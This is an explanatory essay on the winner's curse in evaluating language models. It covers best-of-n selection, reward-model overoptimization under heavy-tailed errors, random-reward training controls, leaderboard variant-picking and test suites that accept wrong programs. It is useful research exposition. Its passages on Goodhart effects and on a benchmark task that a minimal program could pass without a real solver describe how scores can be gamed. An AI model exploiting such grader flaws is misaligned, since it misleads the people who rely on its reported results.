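The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect in business decisions and called it the optimizer's curse. An analyst who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. With two equally good projects and independent errors, the higher estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the error.

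*SOTA or Luck? (2026)* applies this to public rankings of language models. If ten models each have a true accuracy of 70%, and each takes its own test of 500 problems, the top score will average about 73%. Keeping the test questions private prevents models from training on them but does not remove this bias, which comes from the limited number of questions. For the same reason, models near the bottom of a ranking tend to score too low.

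The curse can occur even with a single candidate if it must pass a threshold. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of measurement error. The change appears to be an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement overstates its effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average, even though the error averages zero over all measurements.

### Three quantities called by similar names

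Researchers use "winner's curse" for different comparisons. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate two of them and relate both to regret, the loss from failing to pick the best option. In the essay example:

- The selective winner's curse is the winner's score minus its own true quality, about 1,000 − 625 = 375 points.
- The global winner's curse is the winner's score minus the quality of the truly best essay, about 1,000 − 750 = 250 points.
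- Regret is the quality of the truly best essay minus the quality of the winner, about 750 − 625 = 125 points.

The selective curse minus the global curse always equals the regret. A user who wants to know how good the kept essay is needs the selective curse. Someone deciding whether to buy a better evaluator needs the regret, which is how much a perfect evaluator would improve the kept essay.

Hu and Tang use another measure because they study changes to an existing system. They compare the measured gain over the old version with the true gain, so an error in the old version's score matters too. If both versions' scores are 10 points too high, the measured gain is still correct.

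The winning essay is 125 points better than a random pick, even though its score is 375 points too high, so none of these measures shows that selection failed. The winner's curse is a reason to distrust the winning score, but an evaluator that greatly overestimates the winner's quality can still make useful choices.

### Correcting the estimate

One correction is to multiply the winner's lead over the average by h². The essay that scored 1,000 led by 500, and a quarter of that is 125, so the corrected estimate is 500 + 125 = 625. In Hu and Tang's experiments with rewritten prompts, this kind of correction reduced the average overstatement of the winners' advantages from 5.0 percentage points to within 0.6.

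Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged when all scores are equally reliable, but it can change the choice when they aren't. Suppose quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. One candidate scores 80 on a short test with an error of 20, and another scores 70 on a long test with an error of 5. The first score has an h² of 0.2 and shrinks to 56. The second has an h² of 0.8 and shrinks to 66, so the candidate with the lower original score is the better choice.

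Shrinkage requires an estimate of the score's error, which can be hard to get. If the score is an average over many test questions, the variation between questions gives an estimate. Rerunning a reward model usually repeats its mistakes, so estimating its error requires a more trustworthy measure of quality for at least some of the candidates.

The other common correction is to score the winner again on fresh data. In the essay example, a new score with an independent error would average 625. Any single new score could easily be off by 173 points, so a precise estimate needs several. The new scores also can't be used to choose the winner. A user who re-scores the top five essays and keeps the one with the highest new score has made another selection, so that score will be too high as well.

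Setting data aside leaves less for making the choice. In simulations of experiments that compare a few treatments, Berman and colleagues found that no correction was best for every purpose. When the treatments were about equally good, cross-fitting, which chooses on one part of the data, evaluates on the rest and then swaps the parts, gave the least biased estimates. When the treatments differed greatly, the uncorrected estimate was best. To minimize regret, they recommend using all the data to choose.

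### When fresh data repeat the error

Splitting the data works when the new measurement is unbiased, such as an average over new test questions. It can fail when the measurement comes from a fitted model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves this with a simple example.

To put numbers on their example, suppose the benefit of a drug rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, then falls to zero at the maximum. A researcher with unlimited data on randomly chosen doses fits a straight line through zero. The line fits very well, with a typical error of about 6 points. Because it rises all the way, the researcher picks the maximum dose and predicts a benefit of 99.5, when the true benefit is zero. Refitting on a separate half of the data gives the same line and prediction.

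The model is misspecified, meaning that no straight line can match the true curve. Bastani and colleagues show that a model family that includes the truth can fail similarly if the fitting method pulls uncertain estimates towards zero, as many methods do to avoid overfitting. In both cases the errors are concentrated where data are rare, so they barely affect average accuracy, but the search for the best option finds them.

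They also simulated a system that assigns refugees to 43 American locations to increase employment, in a setting where no assignment could do better than a random one. When they evaluated the chosen assignments with the prediction model that had selected them, they found a false employment gain of around 60%. Refitting the models on resampled data often left much of that gain. The simulation shows that this way of evaluating such systems can produce a large reported gain where none exists, though the researchers stress that it does not show that real refugee-matching systems fail.

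For best-of-n, the result matters most when the second evaluator is also a learned model, because it may overrate the same unusual answers as the first even if it was trained on separate data.

### Heavy tails and bugs in the grader

If scoring errors are normally distributed and scores correlate positively with quality, the expected quality of the highest-scoring output keeps rising as the number of samples grows. The result can be very different if extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

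Suppose a grader scores quality exactly, except for a bug that adds ten standard deviations to the score of one output in a thousand, whatever its quality. With 10 draws, the bug rarely matters, and selecting the highest score raises quality by 1.52 standard deviations. With 100 draws, the gain is 2.27. With 1,000 draws, it falls to 1.37, because 63% of the time the pool contains at least one output with the bonus, and such an output gets the highest score. With 10,000 draws, the gain recovers slightly, to about 1.5, because there are usually several such outputs and selection picks the best of them.

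The recovery happens because the bonus has a fixed size. If errors of 20, 50 and 100 standard deviations also occur often enough, a larger pool will keep turning up larger errors. This happens with heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the case where a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and selection keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. They named the bad case after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

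If the errors are heavy-tailed and extreme quality is sufficiently rare by comparison, the average quality of the kept outputs returns to that of an unselected output as the threshold rises. An enormous score is then almost always the result of one enormous error. If instead the probability of a large error falls faster than any exponential, as it does for normal errors, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept outputs rises without limit. (Both theorems require some further technical conditions.)

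The theorems are stated for a threshold, but they also apply to best-of-n because the winner of a pool is a draw that exceeded the second-highest score. That score acts as a threshold that rises as n grows.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and they found no clear evidence of heavy tails. Other researchers have measured that strong selection on a reward model can lower quality. Given their results, Kwa and colleagues suspect that this usually happens because the reward model's errors depend on quality.

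Kwa and colleagues give an example in which an evaluator is right on average at every level of quality and still fails. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs within one standard deviation of average are scored with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored exactly. Almost all very high scores then belong to middling outputs with lucky errors. Average quality among the top scores tends to one standard deviation above average, because the better middling outputs need less luck. The paper states that it tends to zero, but its main point still holds, since quality stops rising however strong the selection becomes.

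### Right and wrong answers with different spreads

Many targets are either right or wrong, and for these, picking the highest score can fail even when scores are normally distributed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

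Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With two draws, selection helps, because a right answer usually beats a wrong one. As n grows, the spread matters more than the average, since the best of many draws lies several standard deviations out. The highest wrong answer eventually overtakes the highest right answer, and accuracy falls towards zero. Yano and colleagues estimate that this happens at around

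n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at about 3,000 draws. Raising the standard deviation for wrong answers to 1.5 lowers the crossover to about 7. The formula gives only a rough scale, not the exact number of draws that maximizes accuracy, but the result is clearly sensitive to a small difference in spread.

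When the scores of right and wrong answers are equally spread and right answers have the higher average, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of draws grows, but much more slowly than with an oracle, whose failure rate falls exponentially.

### A pool with nothing to choose

The gain formula multiplies by the standard deviation of quality, so if all the candidates are equally good, the gain is zero for every evaluator and every n. Their scores may still differ because of errors, and the highest of 100 scores will then be, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.

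Similar candidates cause a milder version of this problem. In an example from genetics, tsvibt notes that siblings have half the genetic variance of the whole population. Their standard deviation is therefore about 71% of the population's, so choosing among siblings gains about 71% as much as choosing among the same number of strangers. The candidates for one prompt are like siblings because selection can gain only from the differences between them.

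### Where real pools depart from the formula

Real quality often has a ceiling. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the best of 100 draws is on average 1.70 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for a normal distribution. No draw can be more than 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, however many are taken. Pass-or-fail scores differ even more from a normal distribution, because all passing candidates are tied.

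Real candidate pools also contain duplicates. If a pool of 100 contains only ten distinct answers and the evaluator gives identical answers the same score, the expected maximum is closer to that for 10 draws than for 100. A scoring error that raises every score by the same amount does not affect the choice, but one that raises only the scores of a group of similar wrong answers can make one of them likely to win.

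The assumption that the correlation is stable is the hardest to check. Suppose an evaluator gives high scores to every answer to an easy question and low scores to every answer to a hard one. Its scores will correlate well with correctness across all questions, but they cannot help choose between two answers to the same question. The correlation can also change near the top of the range, as it does when scores vary more among wrong answers than among right ones. A developer who checks an evaluator on 200 ordinary outputs will usually see none from the highest-scoring thousandth, where the top scorer in a pool of 1,000 typically falls.

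## Control experiments with random selection and random rewards

An evaluator's scores can correlate well with quality on ordinary outputs, yet the evaluator can still choose badly among the top candidates in a pool. A more direct test is to compare its choices with random choices from the same candidates. Researchers have run similar controls on training by replacing informative rewards with coin flips.

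### Random, tested and oracle picks from one pool

The test needs candidates whose quality the experimenter knows from a source other than the evaluator, such as an answer key. The experimenter then compares the evaluator's pick with a random pick and an oracle pick. The random pick needs no dice, because its expected quality is the average quality of the pool. All three picks have to come from the same pool, since an unusually good pool would make even a coin toss look like a good selector. The result can be expressed as

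share of the gap recovered = (tested pick − random pick) / (oracle pick − random pick).

The share is 1 for an oracle, averages 0 for random selection, and is negative for an evaluator that does worse than chance. In the earlier example of ten draws at 10%, an evaluator that picks a correct output 40% of the time recovers 30 of the 55 available percentage points, or about 55%.

It would be expensive to draw new pools for every value of n. An experimenter can instead draw one larger pool of M candidates, rank them by score, and calculate the average result over every subset of n. The candidate at rank r, where rank 1 has the highest score, wins a subset if it is in the subset and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are M − r lower-ranked candidates to choose those members from, so

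expected accuracy = Σ o_r × C(M − r, n − 1) / C(M, n),

where the sum runs over all ranks, o_r is 1 if the candidate at rank r is right and 0 otherwise, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

In the earlier question about the divisors of 360, the scores ranked the answers 18, 24, 24 and 12, and only the 24s are right. Of the six possible pairs, the top-ranked answer is picked in three, the next in two and the third in one, so the expected accuracy with two draws is 3/6, the same as for a random pick. It falls to 1/4 with three draws and to zero with all four. The oracle pick is right in 5/6 of pairs and in every larger subset. One question is weak evidence about an evaluator, but averaging the same calculation over many questions gives a curve for each of the three picks.

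In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report such curves for questions that require a model to apply written rules to a case, such as whether a basketball transaction complies with the rules. Six language models each wrote a pool of 16 responses per prompt. The researchers trained a reward model to recognise responses that state all the grounds their decision requires, then used it to choose from each pool. The table gives the accuracy of the decisions in the chosen responses. The shares in the last column can be calculated from the other figures.

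| Candidates | Random pick | Reward model's pick | Oracle pick | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 75.8% | 78.9% | 50% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 78.3% | 83.6% | 52% |
| 8 | 72.6% | 80.6% | 87.1% | 55% |
| 16 | 72.6% | 82.5% | 89.6% | 58% |

The reward model clearly beats chance, but with 16 candidates it scores about seven points below the oracle. The oracle reaches only 89.6% because some pools contain no right answer.

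The reward model recovers 58% of the gap between random and oracle selection when the target is a correct decision, but only 38% when the target is a response with complete grounds, which it was trained for. On that second target, the random pick succeeds 51.0% of the time, the reward model's pick 60.7% and the oracle pick 76.4%.

The size of the gain also depends on which pools are counted. Zhao and colleagues report separate results for pools that contain both right and wrong decisions. In these, the reward model raises accuracy from 58.7% to 79.2%, a gain of 20.6 points, compared with 9.9 points across all pools. The selector is the same, but the gain is larger because these results leave out the pools that offered no choice between right and wrong. The share of the gap recovered is lower, at 50%, because leaving pools out also changes how much each task and model counts. A reported gain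 is therefore hard to interpret without the random and oracle figures for the same pools.

### Correcting coverage for guesses

The random pick is a control for the selector, and the blind source described earlier is the control for coverage. On a test with four options per question, the blind source reaches 99% coverage with 16 guesses.

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, propose a correction called bits over random:

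bits over random = log2(observed success rate / success rate of chance).

A score of zero means the success rate is no better than chance, and each additional bit means the ratio of the success rate to the chance rate doubles. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, the score cannot exceed −log2 of the chance rate. The table below applies the measure to coverage on four-option multiple-choice questions.

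| Draws | Coverage of blind guessing | Highest possible bits over random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 68% | 0.55 |
| 8 | 90% | 0.15 |
| 16 | 99% | 0.015 |

A generator that covers every question in 16 draws scores only 0.015 bits, so coverage with this many draws can hardly distinguish an expert from a guesser. A generator with 95% coverage scores −0.06 bits because it does worse than guessing. If each question instead has a thousand equally plausible answers, 16 random guesses cover only 1.6% of questions, and the maximum score is about 6 bits.

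Repantis and colleagues developed the measure for search systems, which succeed if at least one of the K documents they return is relevant. In one test, they counted every message from the same newsgroup as relevant, which made about 572 of 11,314 messages relevant to a typical query. Two search systems found a relevant message among their top 100 results for practically every query. A random selection of 100 messages would have done so about 99% of the time, so both systems scored only 0.01 bits. The researchers' rule of thumb is that success becomes uninformative once chance would produce three to five hits on average, and 16 random guesses among four options would produce an average of four correct answers.

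Bits over random can also hide differences between systems. On a collection of 8.84 million passages, an old keyword method put a relevant passage among its top thousand results for 85.7% of queries, and a modern neural system did so for 98.7%. Their scores were 12.89 and 13.09 bits, which Repantis and colleagues interpret as near-equality, even though the keyword method failed about eleven times as often. When random selection almost never succeeds, any competent system scores close to the maximum, and the success rate is more useful for comparing systems.

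### Training on coin flips

Reasoning models are usually trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several responses to a question and a checker rewards the correct ones. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, for example, the first and third become more likely. A natural control is to assign the rewards by coin flip instead of by correctness.

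The results of this control were surprising. Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that a mathematical language model, Qwen2.5-Math, improved when they rewarded random responses, and even when they rewarded incorrect ones. Other model families benefited less consistently. Mao and colleagues, whose study of random rewards supplied the log2 N bound, review several competing explanations:

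- **Contamination.** If a model saw the test questions during its original training, almost any further training might bring the memorized answers out. Wu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in Qwen2.5. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced lasting gains in their experiments, but random and incorrect rewards did not. Yan and colleagues (2026) traced some of the gains to parts of the network that appear to retrieve memorized answers.
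- **Clipping.** The training method removes the incentive for large changes in a response's probability. Shao and colleagues suggested that this favours responses the model already considers likely. They also saw occasional high-scoring runs without clipping, and Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that clipping does not explain the gains.
- **Starting accuracy.** Chen and colleagues instead pointed out that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong responses, so a coin has fewer opportunities to reward one.

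Mao and colleagues tested these explanations on synthetic word problems, which a model cannot solve by recalling a particular test answer. They used two of the many published checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model. The first came from the end of general pre-training, and the second came slightly later, after another 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of more selective, task-focused text that included similar word problems. The earlier checkpoint solved 2.5% of 200 held-out problems and the later one solved 13.5%.

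To separate the effect of the responses from the effect of the model learning from them, the researchers first had each frozen checkpoint write four responses to each of 500 questions. They assigned each response a reward by coin flip, then trained both checkpoints on the same responses with the same rewards. They repeated this 16 times for each combination.

| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average after | Best run after | Average gain, in points |
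|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

A model's starting accuracy affects which responses it produces, but here both checkpoints learned from the same responses, so any difference between them must come from the checkpoints themselves. The later checkpoint gained more on average, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. Of the six statistical tests the researchers planned in advance, only one remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. That test found that the later checkpoint's accuracy changed more when both learned from the earlier checkpoint's responses, but it counted gains and losses alike, so it does not show that the later checkpoint improved more.

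Neither checkpoint could have learned from the rewards which answers were right. Mao and colleagues prove this by imagining two training runs with the same random draws but different answer keys. Neither the coin flips nor the updates depend on the key, so the two runs are identical at every step. For any fixed set of responses, the coin flips push the model towards and away from each response equally often, and the average push is zero. A single run can still drift far, as a random walk can, in a direction that depends on the model and its prompts.

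### What training did and what picking did

The best of the 16 runs trained with random rewards improved from 13.5% to 80.0% accuracy, a gain of 66.5 points. A run picked at random from the same 16 would have scored 18.0% on average, so training accounts for 4.5 points of the gain and picking the best run accounts for the other 62.

Even the 4.5-point average gain comes largely from the best run. Without it, the average gain is about 0.4 points. The median run ended at 11.5%, below where it started, and nine of the 16 runs lost accuracy. The later checkpoint's results on its own responses are more robust. The median run ended at 19%, and the average gain without the best run is still nearly 12 points.

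The selected model, which scored 80.0%, really was much better at these problems under the study's scoring rule. With 200 test problems, the standard error of such a score is about 3 points, so the winner's curse could explain only a few of the 62 points. But the picker, unlike the coin, had an answer key. Choosing one run from 16 can carry up to four bits of information about that key, which was enough to separate one very good run from many poor ones. The result therefore shows that random training can occasionally reach 80%, but not that a user without an answer key could expect a score close to that.

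In another of the study's experiments, the researchers trained a checkpoint from the end of the task-focused phase on questions made of random tokens, still surrounded by an instruction to solve a mathematical problem. Average accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.5%, but the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%, so the improvement depended entirely on selecting that run. When the researchers removed the instruction as well, all 32 runs stayed close to the starting accuracy. This suggests that the model could use the instruction even though the question was meaningless.

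Choosing when to stop is another form of selection. Across 96 random-reward runs from 12 checkpoints in the task-focused phase, 35 reached at least 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 were still at or above 50% at the end. Reporting each run's peak instead of its final score would more than double the number of successes. Mao and colleagues also selected some of their training settings before the main experiments, after 1,224 exploratory runs. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover earlier choices made with an answer key.

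The measured effect of training also depends on the scoring rule. Some checkpoints answered a question, then invented and answered another, and the main scoring rule could take its number from the invented question. Scoring only the text before the invented question raised the earlier checkpoint's accuracy before training from 2.5% to 41.5%, but the later one's only from 13.5% to 14.5%. Under this rule, training lowered the earlier checkpoint's average accuracy and raised the later one's to 38% or 39%, depending on the source of the responses, so the average effect of random-reward training on the later checkpoint is much larger than 4.5 points. Under a stricter rule that required the requested answer format, the later checkpoint's accuracy instead fell from 7.0% to below 3%. Some of the change was probably in the form of the answers rather than the arithmetic.

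Contamination remains a plausible explanation for some benchmark gains, but it can't explain all of them, since some runs improved greatly on newly generated problems. Familiarity with similar problems may still have helped. Random rewards were also much less reliable on average than correct ones. When the later checkpoint trained on its own fresh responses, all four runs with correct rewards ended above 98%, while the eight runs with random rewards ended between 2.5% and 77.5%.

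### Hand-picked texts and leaderboard entries

The same separation applies to published examples. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, users shared striking stories, poems and essays, and sceptics asked how many failures those users had thrown away. In September 2020, the *Guardian* published an opinion piece under GPT-3's name. In a note, the editors explained that the model had produced eight essays and that they had combined the best parts of each. Critics objected that readers could not tell how much of the quality came from the model and how much from the editors.

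One proposal for settling such disputes is to count the curator's choices in bits. Picking one essay from eight takes at most three bits. Picking each of an essay's ten paragraphs from eight versions takes up to 30 bits, equivalent to choosing one essay from about a billion. This fits the earlier finding that choosing parts separately gains more than choosing whole outputs.

Thirty bits is still little compared with the text itself. Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 500-word essay contains more than 2,000 bits, and picking can't have supplied most of them. But, as with the two programs earlier, a bit count doesn't measure how much each choice improved the result. To measure that, readers would have to rate all eight essays without knowing which one the editors preferred. The average rating would be the expected score of a random pick, and the gap between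 it and the chosen essay's rating would be the editors' contribution.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on votes between pairs of anonymous model responses. It found that some companies could test several private variants and publish only the score they preferred. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

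If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the winner's curse would make the highest score about 20 points too high on average. If the variants differed in quality, some of the winner's lead would be real, and choosing that variant would be ordinary product development. But another company that submitted only one model would still be at a disadvantage in the ranking, and readers could not tell why from the published score alone. They need the number of variants tested, and preferably all their scores.

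Defenders of GPT-3 had a reasonable reply to the charge of cherry-picking. Gwern Branwen, a writer who published a large collection of GPT-3's texts in 2020, argued that samples can prove that a model has some knowledge but cannot prove that it lacks it, because a bad answer may result from a bad prompt. On this view, a sceptic who reports the failure of one careless prompt understates the model's ability, just as an enthusiast who reports the best of 50 attempts overstates it.

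Mao and colleagues' scoring results show how large this understatement can be. For one checkpoint of a newer model, OLMo-3, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 53% when the same responses were scored only up to the first blank line or the start of a new question. This 37.5-point difference is comparable to the gains from picking the best run, but it came from correcting a poor test that had understated the model's existing ability.

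Despite this reply, prompts still need the same test. Selecting the best of 20 prompts can also introduce as much as 4.3 bits of information, so anyone who does this should report the chosen prompt's average result on new questions.

### What random controls can rule out

If an evaluator's picks beat random picks from the same pools by more than sampling error, neither chance nor the quality of the pools can explain the difference. The evaluator must be using something related to the target, though perhaps not what its designers intended. Zhao and colleagues also trained a reward model that is given only the prompt and the final decision, without the reasoning. With 16 candidates, its picks are right 80.8% of the time, which recovers 48% of the gap. Beating a random pick on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a selector can follow an argument. The model without access to the reasoning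 is a better control for that claim, and the main reward model beats it by only 1.7 points.

The same reasoning applies to other shortcuts. If an evaluator might simply prefer long responses, the experiment should include a selector that always picks the longest. Comparing the evaluator only with random selection would not reveal this preference if longer responses happen to be better in the pools tested.

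A model can't learn the right answers from random rewards, but information can still come from the prompts, the model's earlier training, or the choice of which run to report. A model that improves under random rewards has therefore not created knowledge from noise, and its improvement doesn't show that correct rewards are useless. Researchers need to compare a gain under correct rewards with a random-reward run before they credit all of it to the rewards.

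A failure to beat chance can also mislead if the outputs in each pool did not differ in quality or if the experiment was too small. Mao and colleagues calculate that if none of eight runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 37%.

All these comparisons depend on the answer key. If the key was produced by a model that makes the same mistakes as the evaluator, the evaluator's picks will score higher than random ones even when they are no better. Adding more random picks cannot reveal this, because they are scored against the same faulty key.

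## Experiments in which tests or proof checkers pick the answer

For some tasks, a program such as a proof checker or test suite can replace an answer key. Extra attempts can then keep helping long after they would have stopped helping with other evaluators. But a test suite can pass a wrong program, and even a low rate of such errors limits what selection can achieve.

### Thousands of attempts per problem

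Brown and colleagues measured how coverage grows with the number of attempts on five benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematical word problems. MiniF2F-MATH requires proofs in Lean, a formal language with a proof checker. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite contains reported problems from real software projects, which a model must fix by editing the code. The researchers drew 10,000 independent answers per problem, except on SWE-bench Lite, where they stopped at 250 and each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing files.

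On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Extra attempts could also be cheaper than a better model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt with OpenAI's GPT-4o in the same software framework fixed 24% for $39. The relative gains were largest for small models. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

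All these multi-attempt figures measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. They therefore equal the success rate of a selector that always picks a correct attempt when there is one. On SWE-bench Lite, the same tests were used to select and grade the fix, so the 56% is the share of issues for which at least one sampled fix passed those tests. A developer with a new bug report may not have tests that good.

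*SWE-World* (2026) describes a more practical kind of selection on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of 500 problems. A verifier model predicted the test results without running the tests, and the system submitted the attempt with the best predicted result. This raised the share of fixed problems from 55.0% with one attempt to 68.2% with eight. Two older verifiers reached only 59.4% and 59.6% with attempts from the same agent, so the 13-point gain depended heavily on the verifier. The newer agent started from a much higher success rate than the 2024 model, although the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

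### Why coverage follows a power law

If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. When p is 0.1, every 22 extra attempts cut that chance to about a tenth of its previous value.

Across a whole benchmark, the share of unsolved problems usually falls much more slowly, roughly following a power law, k^(−b) for some constant b, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share by about the same factor. Brown and colleagues fitted a closely related curve, in which the negative logarithm of coverage follows the power law. The two curves are nearly the same once coverage is high. Their curve fitted most models and tasks well but some poorly, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean proofs.

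Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how exponential curves for single problems can add up to a power law. Suppose the success probabilities of the problems in a benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The unsolved share after k attempts is then

∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1), where the integral runs from 0 to 1.

After ten attempts, 9% of the problems remain unsolved, and after a hundred, 1%. If every problem instead had a 50% chance of success per attempt, the average of the even spread, only 0.1% would remain unsolved after ten attempts, because there would be no hard problems.

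More generally, after k attempts, the generator has solved most problems whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, and few of those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If that share shrinks in proportion to (1/k)^b as k grows, the unsolved share follows the same power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of success probabilities p near zero is C·p^(b−1), the share of problems still unsolved after k samples approaches C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation, in which substituting z = pk turns (1 − p)^k into approximately e^(−z) and leaves an integral that is the gamma function. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in coverage implies this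 density near zero.

They checked the explanation on Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 MATH problems. Coverage on each problem improved exponentially, and the success probabilities were concentrated near zero, as predicted. The explanation also gives a better way to forecast coverage, which is to fit the distribution of success probabilities and then calculate the curve from it. On simulated data, this method estimated b with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting the curve directly.

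An average success rate can be very misleading about how many problems a model will solve at least once in ten attempts. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers MATH problems correctly 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. The success rates measured on each problem imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

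### Problems with no chance of success

A problem with a success probability of exactly zero stays unsolved however many attempts the generator makes. The theory paper *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) states that coverage therefore approaches one minus the share of such problems as the number of attempts grows. This is why the imaginary model B, which was always wrong on half of the problems, could never cover more than 50%.

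A limited number of attempts usually can't show whether a problem's success probability is zero or just very small. The same paper constructs two imaginary benchmarks, both with an average success rate of 10% and the same correlation between attempts at the same problem. In one, success probabilities vary smoothly across problems, and every problem has some chance of being solved. In the other, 53% of the problems have a 19% chance each and the rest have none. The table gives the coverage that the paper's formulas imply.

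| Attempts | Every problem has some chance | 47% of problems have none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 35% | 34% |
| 10 | 52% | 46% |
| 100 | 90% | 53% |
| No limit | 100% | 53% |

A developer who stopped at five attempts would see practically the same results on both benchmarks and could not tell whether more attempts would solve nearly all the problems or only about half.

Brown and colleagues found that no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts at each. They suspect that the models saw too little code in training. If a model fails 10,000 times on a problem, its chance of success per attempt is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence, but may not be zero.

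Much stronger systems leave some problems unsolved too. Iyengar compared 175 systems from various developers that had been submitted to SWE-bench Verified, and found 26 of its 500 problems that none of them solved. An oracle choosing among all 175 submissions would solve the other 94.8%. The remaining 26 may be too hard for these systems, or the benchmark may reject correct fixes. Brown and colleagues found such an error in GSM8K, where one wrong entry in the answer key kept Llama-3-70B-Instruct from reaching 100% coverage.

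### When the checker makes mistakes

A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof of the formal statement it is given, but that statement may not match what the user meant. Test suites are less reliable because they check only a limited number of inputs.

The effect of such mistakes follows from three numbers. Let p be the chance that a candidate is right, t the true positive rate (the share of right candidates that the checker accepts) and f the false positive rate (the share of wrong candidates that it accepts). A candidate is both right and accepted with probability tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The total chance of acceptance is

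s = tp + f(1 − p).

Suppose a user draws N independent candidates and submits one at random from those the checker accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. The checker accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Each accepted candidate is right with probability tp/s, and picking one at random does not change that. Therefore

success rate = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves this formula and extends it to pools from several generators. For the generator that is right 10% of the time, a checker that accepts 95% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones gives a tp of 0.095 and an s of 0.14, so an accepted candidate is right 68% of the time.

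| Draws | Checker's pick is right | Oracle pick is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 36% | 41% |
| 10 | 53% | 65% |
| 20 | 65% | 88% |
| 50 | 68% | 99.5% |

With a few draws, the checker does nearly as well as an oracle. As the number of draws grows, the checker almost always accepts at least one candidate, and the success rate levels off at tp/s, or 68%. More draws can't raise this limit because they don't change the expected share of accepted candidates that are right. If t equals f, acceptance is unrelated to correctness, and the limit is p, the success rate of a random pick.

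Reducing false positives raises the ceiling much more than reducing false negatives. The odds that an accepted candidate is right are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f, where p is the share of candidates that are right, and t and f are the shares of right and wrong candidates that are accepted. Raising t from 95% to 100% would lift the ceiling only from 68% to 69%, while lowering f from 5% to 1% would lift it to 91%. The user can make up for a rejected right answer by drawing more samples, but an accepted wrong answer can end the search.

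*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of a benchmark for coding agents. The audit found 28 defects in the checkers, of which 24 rejected correct work and only two accepted incorrect work. One task appeared to test whether an agent could write a program that solves partial differential equations, but a minimal program could pass without a real solver. Passing was therefore no evidence of that ability, although the three strongest models did write real solvers.

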